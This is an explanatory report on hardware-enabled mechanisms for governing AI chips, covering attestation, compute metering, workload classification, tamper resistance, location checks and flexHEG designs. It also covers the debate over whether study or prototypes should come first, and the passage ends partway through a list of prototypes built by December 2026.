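# Open technical questions in AI chip governance, and whether study or prototypes would settle them faster

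## What it means to govern AI chips through hardware, and what is still undecided

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to AI hardware that report or limit its use. Researchers have proposed using them to enforce export controls and, more ambitiously, to let rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Some could run as a software change on chips already in data centres. Many of the most important exist only as designs, and four technical questions hold them back: whether a monitor can detect AI training, whether it can count the computation correctly, whether the chip's owner can interfere, and who controls the keys and the rules.

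It is also unsettled how best to answer those questions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, stresses the need for further research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) accepts that several technical problems remain open but calls for work towards production-ready devices to start as soon as possible. James Petrie is an author of both papers, so they hardly represent opposing camps. They differ on the order of work, particularly how much analysis and measurement should come before anyone builds.

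### Chips, clusters and compute

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic that neural networks need, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and it is fast because it does many simple calculations at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), including the H100, which comes up throughout the governance literature. Developers use such chips both to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) over a great deal of data, and to run the finished model, which is called inference. The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation.

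A single chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster through high-bandwidth links. O’Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at the frontier. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 100,000 of them reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 250,000 seconds, or roughly three days. Above that threshold, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. When the run reaches it, each chip has done only 10²⁰ FLOP, so a regulator could not tell from one chip's reading that the run had crossed the threshold.

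AI chips attract regulators because they are physical. Unlike data and code, which anyone can copy around the world, a chip sits in one place and comes from a supply chain with very few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

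Laws already include compute thresholds without any such hardware to support them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU, American and British approaches and found that any compute figures they use come from developers, and that no jurisdiction had set up an independent technical way to check them.

### What a mechanism would report or enforce

A verifier, meaning the regulator, treaty body or other party that checks what the chips do, might want to know how much compute was used and for what kind of work, since most rules treat training differently from inference and don't cover weather simulation. The verifier may also want to know which chips worked together, because an operator could declare only half a cluster. Location matters for export controls, and a chip can give evidence of its location by answering timed challenges from servers at known places.

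Enforcement goes further, because the hardware limits what its owner can do. One proposal would let an accelerator exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of partner chips, so that nobody could combine many small groups into one large training cluster. Another is the usage licence, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip slows down or stops. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that covers a set amount of computation. It names a single device and carries a serial number, so the owner cannot copy it to other chips or use it twice.

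A mechanism can report violations or enforce rules without doing both, though the two functions are often treated as one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for instance, covers methods that detect violations and leave the response to others.

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In mid-November it was still being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

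### A chip sends a signed report

A company might train a model on a large cluster and tell a regulator that the run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company is the operator, the party that owns or runs the chips and may want to hide what the chips do. The regulator is the verifier, which wants evidence from the chips themselves.

The evidence starts with a pair of linked cryptographic keys that each chip gets at the factory. The private key stays inside the chip and produces signatures. The verifier holds the public key, which can check those signatures but cannot make them. The small part of the chip that protects the private key is called the root of trust because the other security checks depend on it. Nvidia fuses such keys into the H100 during manufacture.

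When the operator switches the chip on, secure boot checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, was signed with an approved key. If it was not, the chip does not start. Without this check, the operator could load firmware that halves every reading before anyone sees it.

During the training run, meters on the chip record its activity. Ideally, the readings are collected inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter by software. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that this lets the verifier trust the area's output while the company keeps its code and data private.

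The next step is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. The chip combines its reading with a digital fingerprint of its firmware and a random number that the verifier has just sent, then signs all three with its private key. The random number stops the operator from resending an old report. The verifier checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with its list of approved firmware, and adds the reading to those from the other chips. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out the standard terms for this exchange, in which the device is the attester and the party that acts on the verifier's finding is the relying party. Here the regulator is both the verifier and the relying party, though a treaty could divide these roles.

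A valid signature only ties the report to a particular key and firmware version. The meter may still have measured the wrong thing, and many other chips may have sent no report.

### Four questions about one report

If a chip's report shows 10²⁰ operations, the verifier cannot tell from that number whether the chip spent three days training a model or answering customers' queries. Workload classification means distinguishing these uses by outside signs, such as how many accelerators work together, how steadily they run near full speed, and how they pass data to one another. Classifiers do well when the operator has nothing to hide, but an operator could try to evade them by adding pointless computation to blur the pattern or by breaking the job into pieces.

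Even if everyone agrees that a workload is training, the count of its operations may be wrong. Chips can already track clock cycles, energy and data transfers, among other things, but these measures only approximate the number of operations used to train a particular model. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for using clock cycles because they are easy to track and harder to tamper with than the alternatives. But the clock keeps running while a chip waits for data, so cycles alone tend to overstate the useful work. The verifier must also add up the readings across the whole training run, which may span several data centres, without double-counting or missing any chips.

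All of this assumes that the operator has not tampered with the hardware. That is a strong assumption, because the operator has the chip in its own building and can take as long as it likes. Chip makers did not design their existing security features for this case. Ansari notes, drawing on work by the research organisation RAND, that the H100's protections are meant for cloud computing, where several customers share a machine, and do not shield the chip's operation from physical attack. The consequences could spread well beyond one device, because an operator who reads out a private key can load it onto other hardware and sign whatever it likes.

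The fourth question, who controls the updates and the rules, would remain even if the chip were unbreakable. Firmware has bugs, so somebody must be able to sign new versions, and whoever can do that can also replace an accurate meter with one that undercounts. Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor, which is auditable, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and checks agreed rules. They leave open who would set those rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. In their design, the guarantee processor could also block the chip unless the owner installs an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. This keeps security fixes current but gives considerable power to whoever issues the updates. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes inspection between hostile governments as its hardest case, and there the operator also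 has good reason to fear the verifier's software.

These questions depend on each other, but unevenly. Even an excellent classifier or an exact meter is useless if the operator can forge the readings that go into it. Strong physical protection does nothing against a bad update that carries a valid signature. A verifier can sometimes do without recognition, because if a trustworthy count shows that all of an operator's chips together did less work than the threshold, the kind of work does not matter. An attacker does not always need to defeat every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that where a rule caps the size of clusters, a few compromised devices could carry training results between groups of chips that are supposed to be separate.

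None of the four questions applies to a chip outside the system. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring works only if it covers every combination of chips large enough to break the agreement. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Better mechanisms on declared chips would not find them.

### How hard the operator will try

Whether a mechanism is good enough depends on its threat model, a statement of who might attack it, with what access and what budget. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings in the CNAS report, and much later work has kept their terms:

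- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. A cloud company under a domestic regulator might fit.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend a good deal but still do not want anyone to catch them. A state that cheats on a treaty while professing to honour it is a natural example.
- In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out, as might be true of a government that has obtained smuggled chips.

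How far the signed report can be trusted differs in each case. Against the cloud company, existing secure boot and attestation may be nearly enough, since breaking them would cost the company money and risk a scandal. The covert state might open some of its chips in a laboratory. A tamper-evident design, which lets an inspector see that someone has interfered with the chip, could deter this, provided that inspectors do visit. The holder of smuggled chips will not admit inspectors and would not be deterred by evidence of tampering. Against that attacker, a chip would have to be tamper-responsive, reliably erasing its keys or disabling itself when it detects interference.

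Ansari sorts attackers by their means instead, into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. These categories do not match the other scheme's one to one. A nation state has the best laboratories in the world but may still be a covert adversary, because it would lose the treaty if it were exposed. This is why Ansari thinks tamper-evident hardware, backed by inspections like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, is the right standard even against states. That seems reasonable for a treaty its members want to keep, but it offers little for export controls once the chips are somewhere inspectors cannot go.

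### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy, the most systematic assessment in this area, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-step scale. The scale builds on technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe in nine steps how far a technology has come from idea to working system.

| Step | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
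| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records; physical inspection; workload classification with a cooperative operator |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries; location checks in software; classification that withstands evasion |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering; proof of training; hardware off-switches |
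| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to implementation | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

Proof of training, in the third row, means that a developer saves snapshots of the model during training so that a verifier can later re-run parts of the process and check whether they match. The off-switches are circuits that stop a chip from working unless someone keeps renewing its licence. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature, while much of what is ready now is record-keeping, inspection or administrative control.

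The ratings deserve some caution. Ansari assigned them from published sources and took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, but the rating for classification under evasion still looks too generous. Ansari acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, so it is hard to know whether only engineering work remains. Other ratings may now be too harsh. Part of the case against trusted execution environments is that they did not yet work across many GPUs, but this comes from a 2025 source in which Nvidia was expected to add the feature in its next generation.

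*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a follow-up paper on mechanisms for inference, makes the scale easier to interpret by defining a mechanism's readiness relative to a named adversary. Fifteen of its 20 inference mechanisms build on technology already in commercial use, yet none is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one step on the other two. That is decent agreement, but the sample is very small and covers the inference mechanisms rather than the chips.

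### What counts as study and what counts as a prototype

Academic study means analysis, proof, simulation, or measurement on existing hardware. A prototype is a working version of all or part of a mechanism, built to test it.

Study is easiest to confuse with prototyping when it involves measurement, because measurement uses real chips and laboratories. A team that records the power use of ordinary H100s during training jobs, to see whether a classifier can identify the jobs from those readings, is conducting a study. So is a team that tries to extract a key from a chip on the market. If the first team then writes firmware that signs the power readings and sends them to a verifier, it has built a prototype, even though it has not made a new chip.

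Prototypes can be modest. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a startup, used the security module of an Intel processor to show how a cryptographic scheme could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired article that CNAS (2024) excerpted. The demonstration needed no custom chip and did not have to withstand a few months of attack by an owner with a laboratory.

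## The case for more study before anything is built

Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, thinks people should temper their enthusiasm for them. In *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, a 2024 post on his blog, he asks proponents to state the benefit they want and check whether software or firmware would provide it. He also warns against confident advocacy this early.

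Location checks show why the benefit of new hardware should be studied before anyone builds it. Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a chip exported to Malaysia is still there. The July 2025 text in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, or signal-timing checks that run in software or firmware, none of which needs a new circuit.

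A verifier can sometimes do without new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors who could read enough of an operator's code could tell permitted workloads from prohibited ones without significant research and development. The operator would give up privacy and security, which a company under domestic law might accept but a rival government probably would not. Heim's test therefore doesn't always count against hardware. Scher and Thiergart also find tamper-proof chips promising, because a verifier could trust them without knowing where they were.

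The warning about advocacy looks more justified now than it did in 2024. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track their users or be switched off remotely. This is one episode, and Chinese officials may have had other reasons to discourage purchases. Still, talk about what chips could do caused diplomatic harm before any governance mechanism was in place to justify it.

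### What the 2024 workshop asked for

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the August 2024 workshop that led to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. In it, O'Gara and colleagues cover four families of mechanism: reports on training and inference, checks on how a cluster is connected, location checks, and usage licences. For each, they sketch a design, list the attacks they can think of, and end with research questions.

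O'Gara and colleagues' main general finding is that governance reverses the usual threat model, because the users whom chip security normally protects may be the attackers. Using existing components such as counters and secure memory for governance would also make them more attractive to attack and a successful attack more harmful, so they consider rigorous testing of these components essential. Research on tamper protection may not apply to AI chips, because much of it concerns smart cards and small controllers, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs fast connections to neighbouring chips.

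*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research agenda by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, supports the case for more study. They found that the trusted execution environment on Nvidia's H100 had received so little independent testing that nobody could say how secure it was in practice. Earlier tests of the equivalent feature on ordinary processors had found numerous potential vulnerabilities. Drawing on the CNAS and RAND reports, they also found limited evidence that tamper protection works in practice.

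Some of these components have a long record, which those who want to build sooner can cite in reply. CNAS noted in December 2024 that hardware features stop iPhones from installing unauthorised applications, that Google uses them to check remotely whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that many video games rely on a security module in the player's machine. Google's use is a weak precedent because Google owns the chips and wants the check to work. The phone and the games are better precedents because the owner may well be the attacker, but a cheating gamer does not have a state's laboratory, and one hacked phone does little damage.

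Another reply is that trusted execution has failed mainly because few customers wanted to pay for strong security. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, makes this case. Intel's version once protected memory against replay attacks, in which an attacker passes off old data as current, but Intel removed the protection because it slowed the processor. Flashbots has an interest in secure hardware, but the example seems fair. It suggests that better components are possible, though it also supports the workshop's view of the present ones. Buyers of AI chips care about speed at least as much as Intel's customers did.

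A weakness of the workshop's approach is its lack of an obvious stopping point. O'Gara and colleagues ask, for instance, how designers can make classification more robust to manipulation, but not how robust it must be before someone should build the monitor. Without such a threshold, a call for more research can justify waiting indefinitely.

### A working demonstration does not show security

A demonstration shows that a mechanism works under the conditions its builders chose. A secure mechanism must withstand every attack that the threat model allows, including those the builders have not thought of, so no number of successful demonstrations can prove that a mechanism is secure.

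Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the location check on H100s. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond of the challenge being sent, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, which makes the estimate less precise, but delays can only make the chip look further away than it is.

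However, the timing locates whichever device holds the key. A second device with a copied key could stay in Malaysia and answer every challenge while the original chip goes elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues describe this attack and conclude that the scheme depends on keys that owners cannot read. A demonstration with an honest owner would succeed even if the owner could read the key.

Small demonstrations also reveal little about rare failures. The workshop's participants worried, for example, about false alarms from tamper-responsive enclosures in large clusters. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each chip gives a false alarm once in ten years. A team testing 20 chips for a month would probably see none. A cluster of 100,000 would have about 27 a day. If each alarm permanently disabled a chip, the operator would lose roughly a tenth of its hardware every year, which no developer would accept.

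Proof of learning shows that a scheme can work and still be insecure, and researchers discovered this without manufacturing a chip. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer could use records of a training run to prove that it had done the computation. They argued that the randomness in training leaves traces that would be hard to reproduce without doing the work. Papers in 2022 and 2023 then showed how to make false proofs with less computation than the training itself would take. Reuel and colleagues add that a later protocol meant to fix the problem had been tested against individual attacks but not combinations of them.

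Those who favor building can fairly reply that study cannot prove security either. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design has a stated property, covers only the properties someone thought to state, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could apply it to every component under all relevant conditions. Attackers also need a specific design to attack. The flaws in proof of learning were found after Jia and colleagues had published a concrete scheme, so the episode is almost as good an argument for cheap, early prototypes that outsiders can try to break as it is for more study.

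Perfect security may also be the wrong standard. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even a flawed location check could alert officials early to suspicious activity and make smuggling riskier. This is convincing for export enforcement, where catching some smugglers is better than catching none, but much less convincing for a treaty, because a state that can forge its reports might use them to reassure the other parties while it cheats.

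### The metric and the attacker come first

A prototype can also work well but measure the wrong thing. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a chip could meter. Clock cycles and energy use show how busy the hardware is, uses of the arithmetic units show how much matrix multiplication it does, and traffic between chips suggests distributed training or inference. A team could build a clock-cycle meter that no laboratory could break, but a verifier would learn almost nothing from it about whether 10,000 chips were working on one model.

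Training methods may change too. A limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed makes sense if a large model needs one tightly connected cluster. If developers learn to train well across many small clusters with slow links between them, the limit will restrict something they no longer need. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken cluster limits and workload reports most, and licences and location checks less. Researchers can use existing machines to study how efficient such training is, and Reuel and colleagues include the question in their agenda. It would be sensible to have a reasonably good answer before designing a product that depends on the cluster.

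The choice of attacker affects the design just as much. A tamper-evident seal can be passive, but a tamper-responsive enclosure has to work even when someone unplugs the chip, which might require an internal battery that lasts through shipping and storage. Building a successful seal would provide little evidence that such a battery would work.

Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor that would receive its rules after manufacture, so its builders need not decide now what to measure. This helps with the metric if the processor has access to the right signals, but not with the attacker, since changing the rules cannot strengthen an enclosure. Being able to change the rules also makes it more important who controls them.

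Building can also reveal neglected questions. Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip whose traffic it checks. A simulation could give an estimate, but a data-centre operator would probably want to see a working device before relying on it.

### Errors in silicon and new ways in

An update can usually fix a firmware bug, but a mistake in the circuits stays for the life of the chip. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, for example, each chip stores the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify, so an owner can't substitute a different key. But if someone steals the issuer's matching private key, every chip of that design will accept forged licences, and no update can replace the stored key.

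The best reply, which comes from the workshop itself, is that chips are replaced often. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last around three years, or that operators move to a new generation every two years. If designers fix known flaws in each new generation, attackers have to keep starting again. This limits the damage, but two or three years of unmonitored training on a flawed generation may be all a rival needs.

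A more basic objection is that the permanence of silicon is a strong reason not to put an untested mechanism into millions of chips, but a prototype doesn't require mass production. Where chip makers won't cooperate, O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing some protections on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. An error there sets the work back a few weeks, so the permanence of silicon is a poor reason not to build ten test devices.

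The worry about new communication channels is harder to dismiss. A chip that reports to a regulator needs such a channel, and an attacker might use it to steal information. If the regulator can also restrict the chip, anyone who breaks into the regulator's systems could disrupt legitimate work on a large scale. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. A researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in it in 1994.

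The size of the danger depends on what data the monitor has to read. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a secure processor could classify workloads from performance counters alone or would have to inspect the memory that holds the model and its data. Counters would reveal fairly little to a thief, while access to memory could expose the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers can study this on existing chips, and designers would then know how much access they have to secure.

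The builders have a good reply on location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the organisation behind the workshop, supports the Chip Security Act and points out that the Act does not require a kill switch. It says that, after a software update, signal timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles without giving anyone hidden access to the system. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. These points do not apply to usage licences, which must be able to slow or stop a chip, or to monitors that read its memory.

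### Where the argument is strongest

Even the workshop's participants saw a drawback to more study. O'Gara and colleagues warn that every delay adds to the stock of chips without any mechanism, and they favour approaches that could work on chips already in use.

Of the four questions, the case for studying first is strongest for recognising training. The chips and their readings already exist, and researchers can imitate a dishonest operator by disguising their own jobs. If they can fool every classifier cheaply, building a secure device to run one would waste money. Otherwise, they will have learned which signals the device must collect. Researchers can also start on counting compute by comparing possible metrics on ordinary hardware, but eventually someone has to build a trustworthy meter and attack it.

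For protection against the owner, the argument justifies testing existing components before anyone relies on them, but not waiting to build new enclosures, because an enclosure for a hot, fast chip must be built before anyone can test whether it resists attack. For control of updates and keys, the argument holds only in part. Analysis can show who could abuse a given arrangement, but a trial with real devices would be better at exposing lost keys, failed updates and other ordinary mistakes.

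## The case for building prototypes now

Anyone who wants trustworthy mechanisms in most frontier data centres by the early 2030s probably has to start building soon, because new hardware spreads slowly. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that chip makers would need roughly one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain important for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation launches, based on figures from Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chip maker starts work in earnest.

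Faster engineering would shorten only the first part. Even with a flawless design, the old chips would take about three years to become obsolete. The wait would be longer if companies bought new chips more slowly, because the old ones would then remain a larger share of the total.

CNAS reached a similar estimate in January 2024. It thought leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years and allowed about four more years for deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Onni Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

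Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies plan to build very large data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may use them for years afterwards. They estimated that a chip maker starting in April 2025, when they published, could not finish adding new circuits inside the chip until around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Only a device added to existing chips, or a firmware change, might have met the 2027 date. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecaster's post from around the start of 2026, reports no active projects on their design. It forecasts wide deployment of the most secure mechanisms in about 2032 to 2037, and of simpler ones fitted to existing chips in about 2029 to 2033. Those dates assume ample funding and willing chip makers.

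Long lead times are a reason to start work early, but they don't by themselves favour building over study. O'Gara and colleagues also cite lead times when they argue that research "cannot be purely reactive", and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some of the research must start early because it has to be done in sequence. The better argument for prototypes is that the lead time begins only when a chip maker commits, and few companies are likely to redesign a flagship product around a mechanism nobody has built. CNAS adds that governments could have the features installed well before deciding whether to use them.

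### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which David Dalrymple first conceived at ARIA, a British government research agency. It combines the guarantee processor with a secure enclosure around the processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of these chips and wants to show that it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Each guarantee processor records its own chip's work and exchanges signed records with the others. After training, the processors can certify that the total was below the threshold without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model. If someone breaks in, a tamper-responsive enclosure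 would wipe the signing keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it.

The guarantee processor can check what the AI chip computed by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chip contains 192 identical computing units. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match the speed of one unit, which would take about half a percent of the whole chip's computing power. A processor that small could be open source, and outsiders could audit it far more easily than an Nvidia chip full of trade secrets.

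Dalrymple (2025) said in *flexHEG*, a February talk, that the device must satisfy both its owner and the authorities. The owner must be able to trust that it will never spy on their work, whatever updates arrive later, and the authorities must be able to trust that the owner cannot run forbidden computations, even with covert help from a foreign government. Dalrymple split the design into six smaller problems and acknowledged that not all of them were completely solved.

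A project at DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers could produce software with no exploitable bugs. Dalrymple expects AI to make the necessary proofs much easier to produce, but he is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack. If this assessment is right, engineers can rely largely on proofs to secure the guarantee processor's code, but somebody has to build the enclosure and try to break it.

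### Four routes to the same design

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add these functions to an AI chip. The faster ones generally give weaker protection.

| Route | What changes | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | New circuits in the AI chip or on its board | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | Needs the chip maker's help and cannot reach existing chips |
| Retrofitted | A separate device, or a replacement for an existing part | 2–4 years if integration is easy | The owner may disconnect it or feed it false data |
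| Firmware | New code on processors the chip already contains | 2–4 years if integration is easy; simple licences sooner | Relies on existing hardware security |
| Software | Programs on the computer that manages the AI chips | Fastest | Can record what ran but cannot stop the owner from running something else |

An owner with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat a quick solution based on firmware. They can load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as secure boot checks the signature, and on an unprotected device the check may wrongly pass.

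*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks throughout each chip. Each would separately check for a current authorisation and prevent essential operations without one, so an attacker could not bypass the off-switch by defeating a single block. The same team had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch as the fastest option. The new design would take longer to deploy because it can only go into chips that haven't been made yet.

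Petrie and Aarne favour having an outside team work on the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider cluster. It already handles the data passing between machines, and Amazon already puts its own controllers into Nvidia's systems, so the part can clearly be replaced. But Amazon owns the data centres, while a nonprofit would have to persuade someone else to install its controller, even if it were excellent.

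Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest measures. Early systems could combine existing confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip works on it, with a custom network controller. Locks, seals and cameras would provide physical security at first, with stronger enclosures added later. CNAS recommends a similar progression from firmware licences to tamper-evident and eventually tamper-proof chips. This approach seems sensible for domestic regulation, where the first stage could be useful on its own. If a state intended to cheat, the early stages would mostly provide practice.

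### Four projects and a public programme

Petrie and Aarne also give a roadmap for an outside team with $10 million to $100 million, divided into four projects:

- A tamper-evident enclosure that operators could use within one to three years. Adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years.
- A guarantee processor. The team would spend 2 to 4 person-years examining existing network controllers and 10 to 40 designing an open-source circuit that manufacturers could include in their own products.
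- An accurate compute graph, meaning a record of which operations the chips performed and how data moved between them. The estimate is about 24 person-years, including tools to translate ordinary AI code into the new format.
- Automated checks that decide from those records whether a job obeyed the rules. Basic checks would take 4 person-years, and more sophisticated ones at least another 10.

Together these come to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. Much of it is study rather than prototyping. The compute-graph project begins by logging what ordinary accelerators do, and a team could develop the automated checks with mathematics and software alone. Under the roadmap, the team can also fall back on simpler ways of classifying workloads if the compute graph proves too hard. So even the people most eager to build would start with a lot of measurement,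 which narrows the dispute over the order of work.

In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple propose an open, publicly backed programme lasting three years and costing about $30 million. It would develop a prototype to readiness level 5 or 6, meaning that it has been shown to work in a realistic setting, and then industry would take over. The programme could follow DARPA's model, with several teams competing on different approaches, or be a focused research organisation, a nonprofit built around one technical goal. Ammann and Dalrymple argue against the usual collection of separate academic grants, which they expect would yield slow, scattered results with little relevance to frontier hardware. They also doubt that companies would do the work unprompted, because none of the usual industry players has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives.

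The programme would cost little compared with a frontier data centre, but the schedule is more of a concern. If work began in January 2027 and chip makers waited for the finished prototype before starting their own, the whole process would end between late 2033 and late 2037. Ammann and Dalrymple want chip designers involved from the beginning, which could save some of that time. Funders have so far offered much less than $30 million. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports about $4 million for flexHEG projects in November 2024, and attributes the later stall to weak incentives for adoption and the difficulty of funding something that may earn little revenue.

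### Leaving the chip alone

Prototypes could also put the mechanism in separate devices that the verifier can inspect or even own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip which both runs AI and checks itself forces a compromise, because tighter security may slow the chip or delay its release. A flaw in the circuits may also mean replacing the whole product, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

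Baker and colleagues' scheme has six layers. One uses security features built into the AI chips. Two use outside devices: network taps, which copy data travelling between chips, and analogue sensors, which measure things like power draw. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so an operator would have to evade all six to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues count flexHEG mainly as a network tap, so the two versions of the case for building prototypes overlap when the guarantee processor is a separate device.

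With analogue sensors, the operator first declares which jobs its chips ran. A small cluster that both sides trust reruns random pieces of those jobs to check the claimed results, while power sensors in the data centre indicate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared jobs explain only part of the energy used, or seem to have run suspiciously slowly, the operator may have hidden other work.

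This avoids most of the problem of protecting the AI chip from its owner. The verifier doesn't rely on any key held in the chip, so the owner gains little by extracting one. It also avoids part of the problem of updates, since the chip maker doesn't have to sign new firmware for the AI chip. It may also work on chips without built-in security features, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether outside measurements could cover every case. The problems of recognising training and counting compute remain, and probably become harder, because the verifier has to infer from outside what an on-chip monitor could read directly.

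The sensors also create problems. The verifier needs access to the building to install them and check that no cable bypasses them. The operator may suspect that a sensor contains spying equipment, and the verifier may suspect that the operator has altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple open design, watch its manufacture, and take apart a random sample of the devices. Using sensors is still progress, because the object that must be protected from tampering is smaller, and a power sensor produces little heat and needs no fast connections. But the trusted cluster also needs protection, and it contains powerful chips.

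*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to work without a processor that both the data centre's operator and the verifier must trust. The gateway would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the data passing through. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and a passive optical splitter would let the operator see exactly what the verifier received. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

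The verifier would need to check only a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much data the site handles. The calculation covers only data that went through the gateway, so people would also have to watch the site for hidden links. The scheme would do more to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the site than to stop the run itself.

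Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to circumvent both the on-chip and off-chip layers until there is substantial progress. They call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### What people had built by December 2026

Several of the parts existed by then, at very different stages:

- Complete guarantee systems. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described a proof of concept under construction from off-the-shelf parts, for less than $5,000 a unit. Its builders wanted a starting point for other researchers and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. An early flexHEG prototype had a public demonstration that November.
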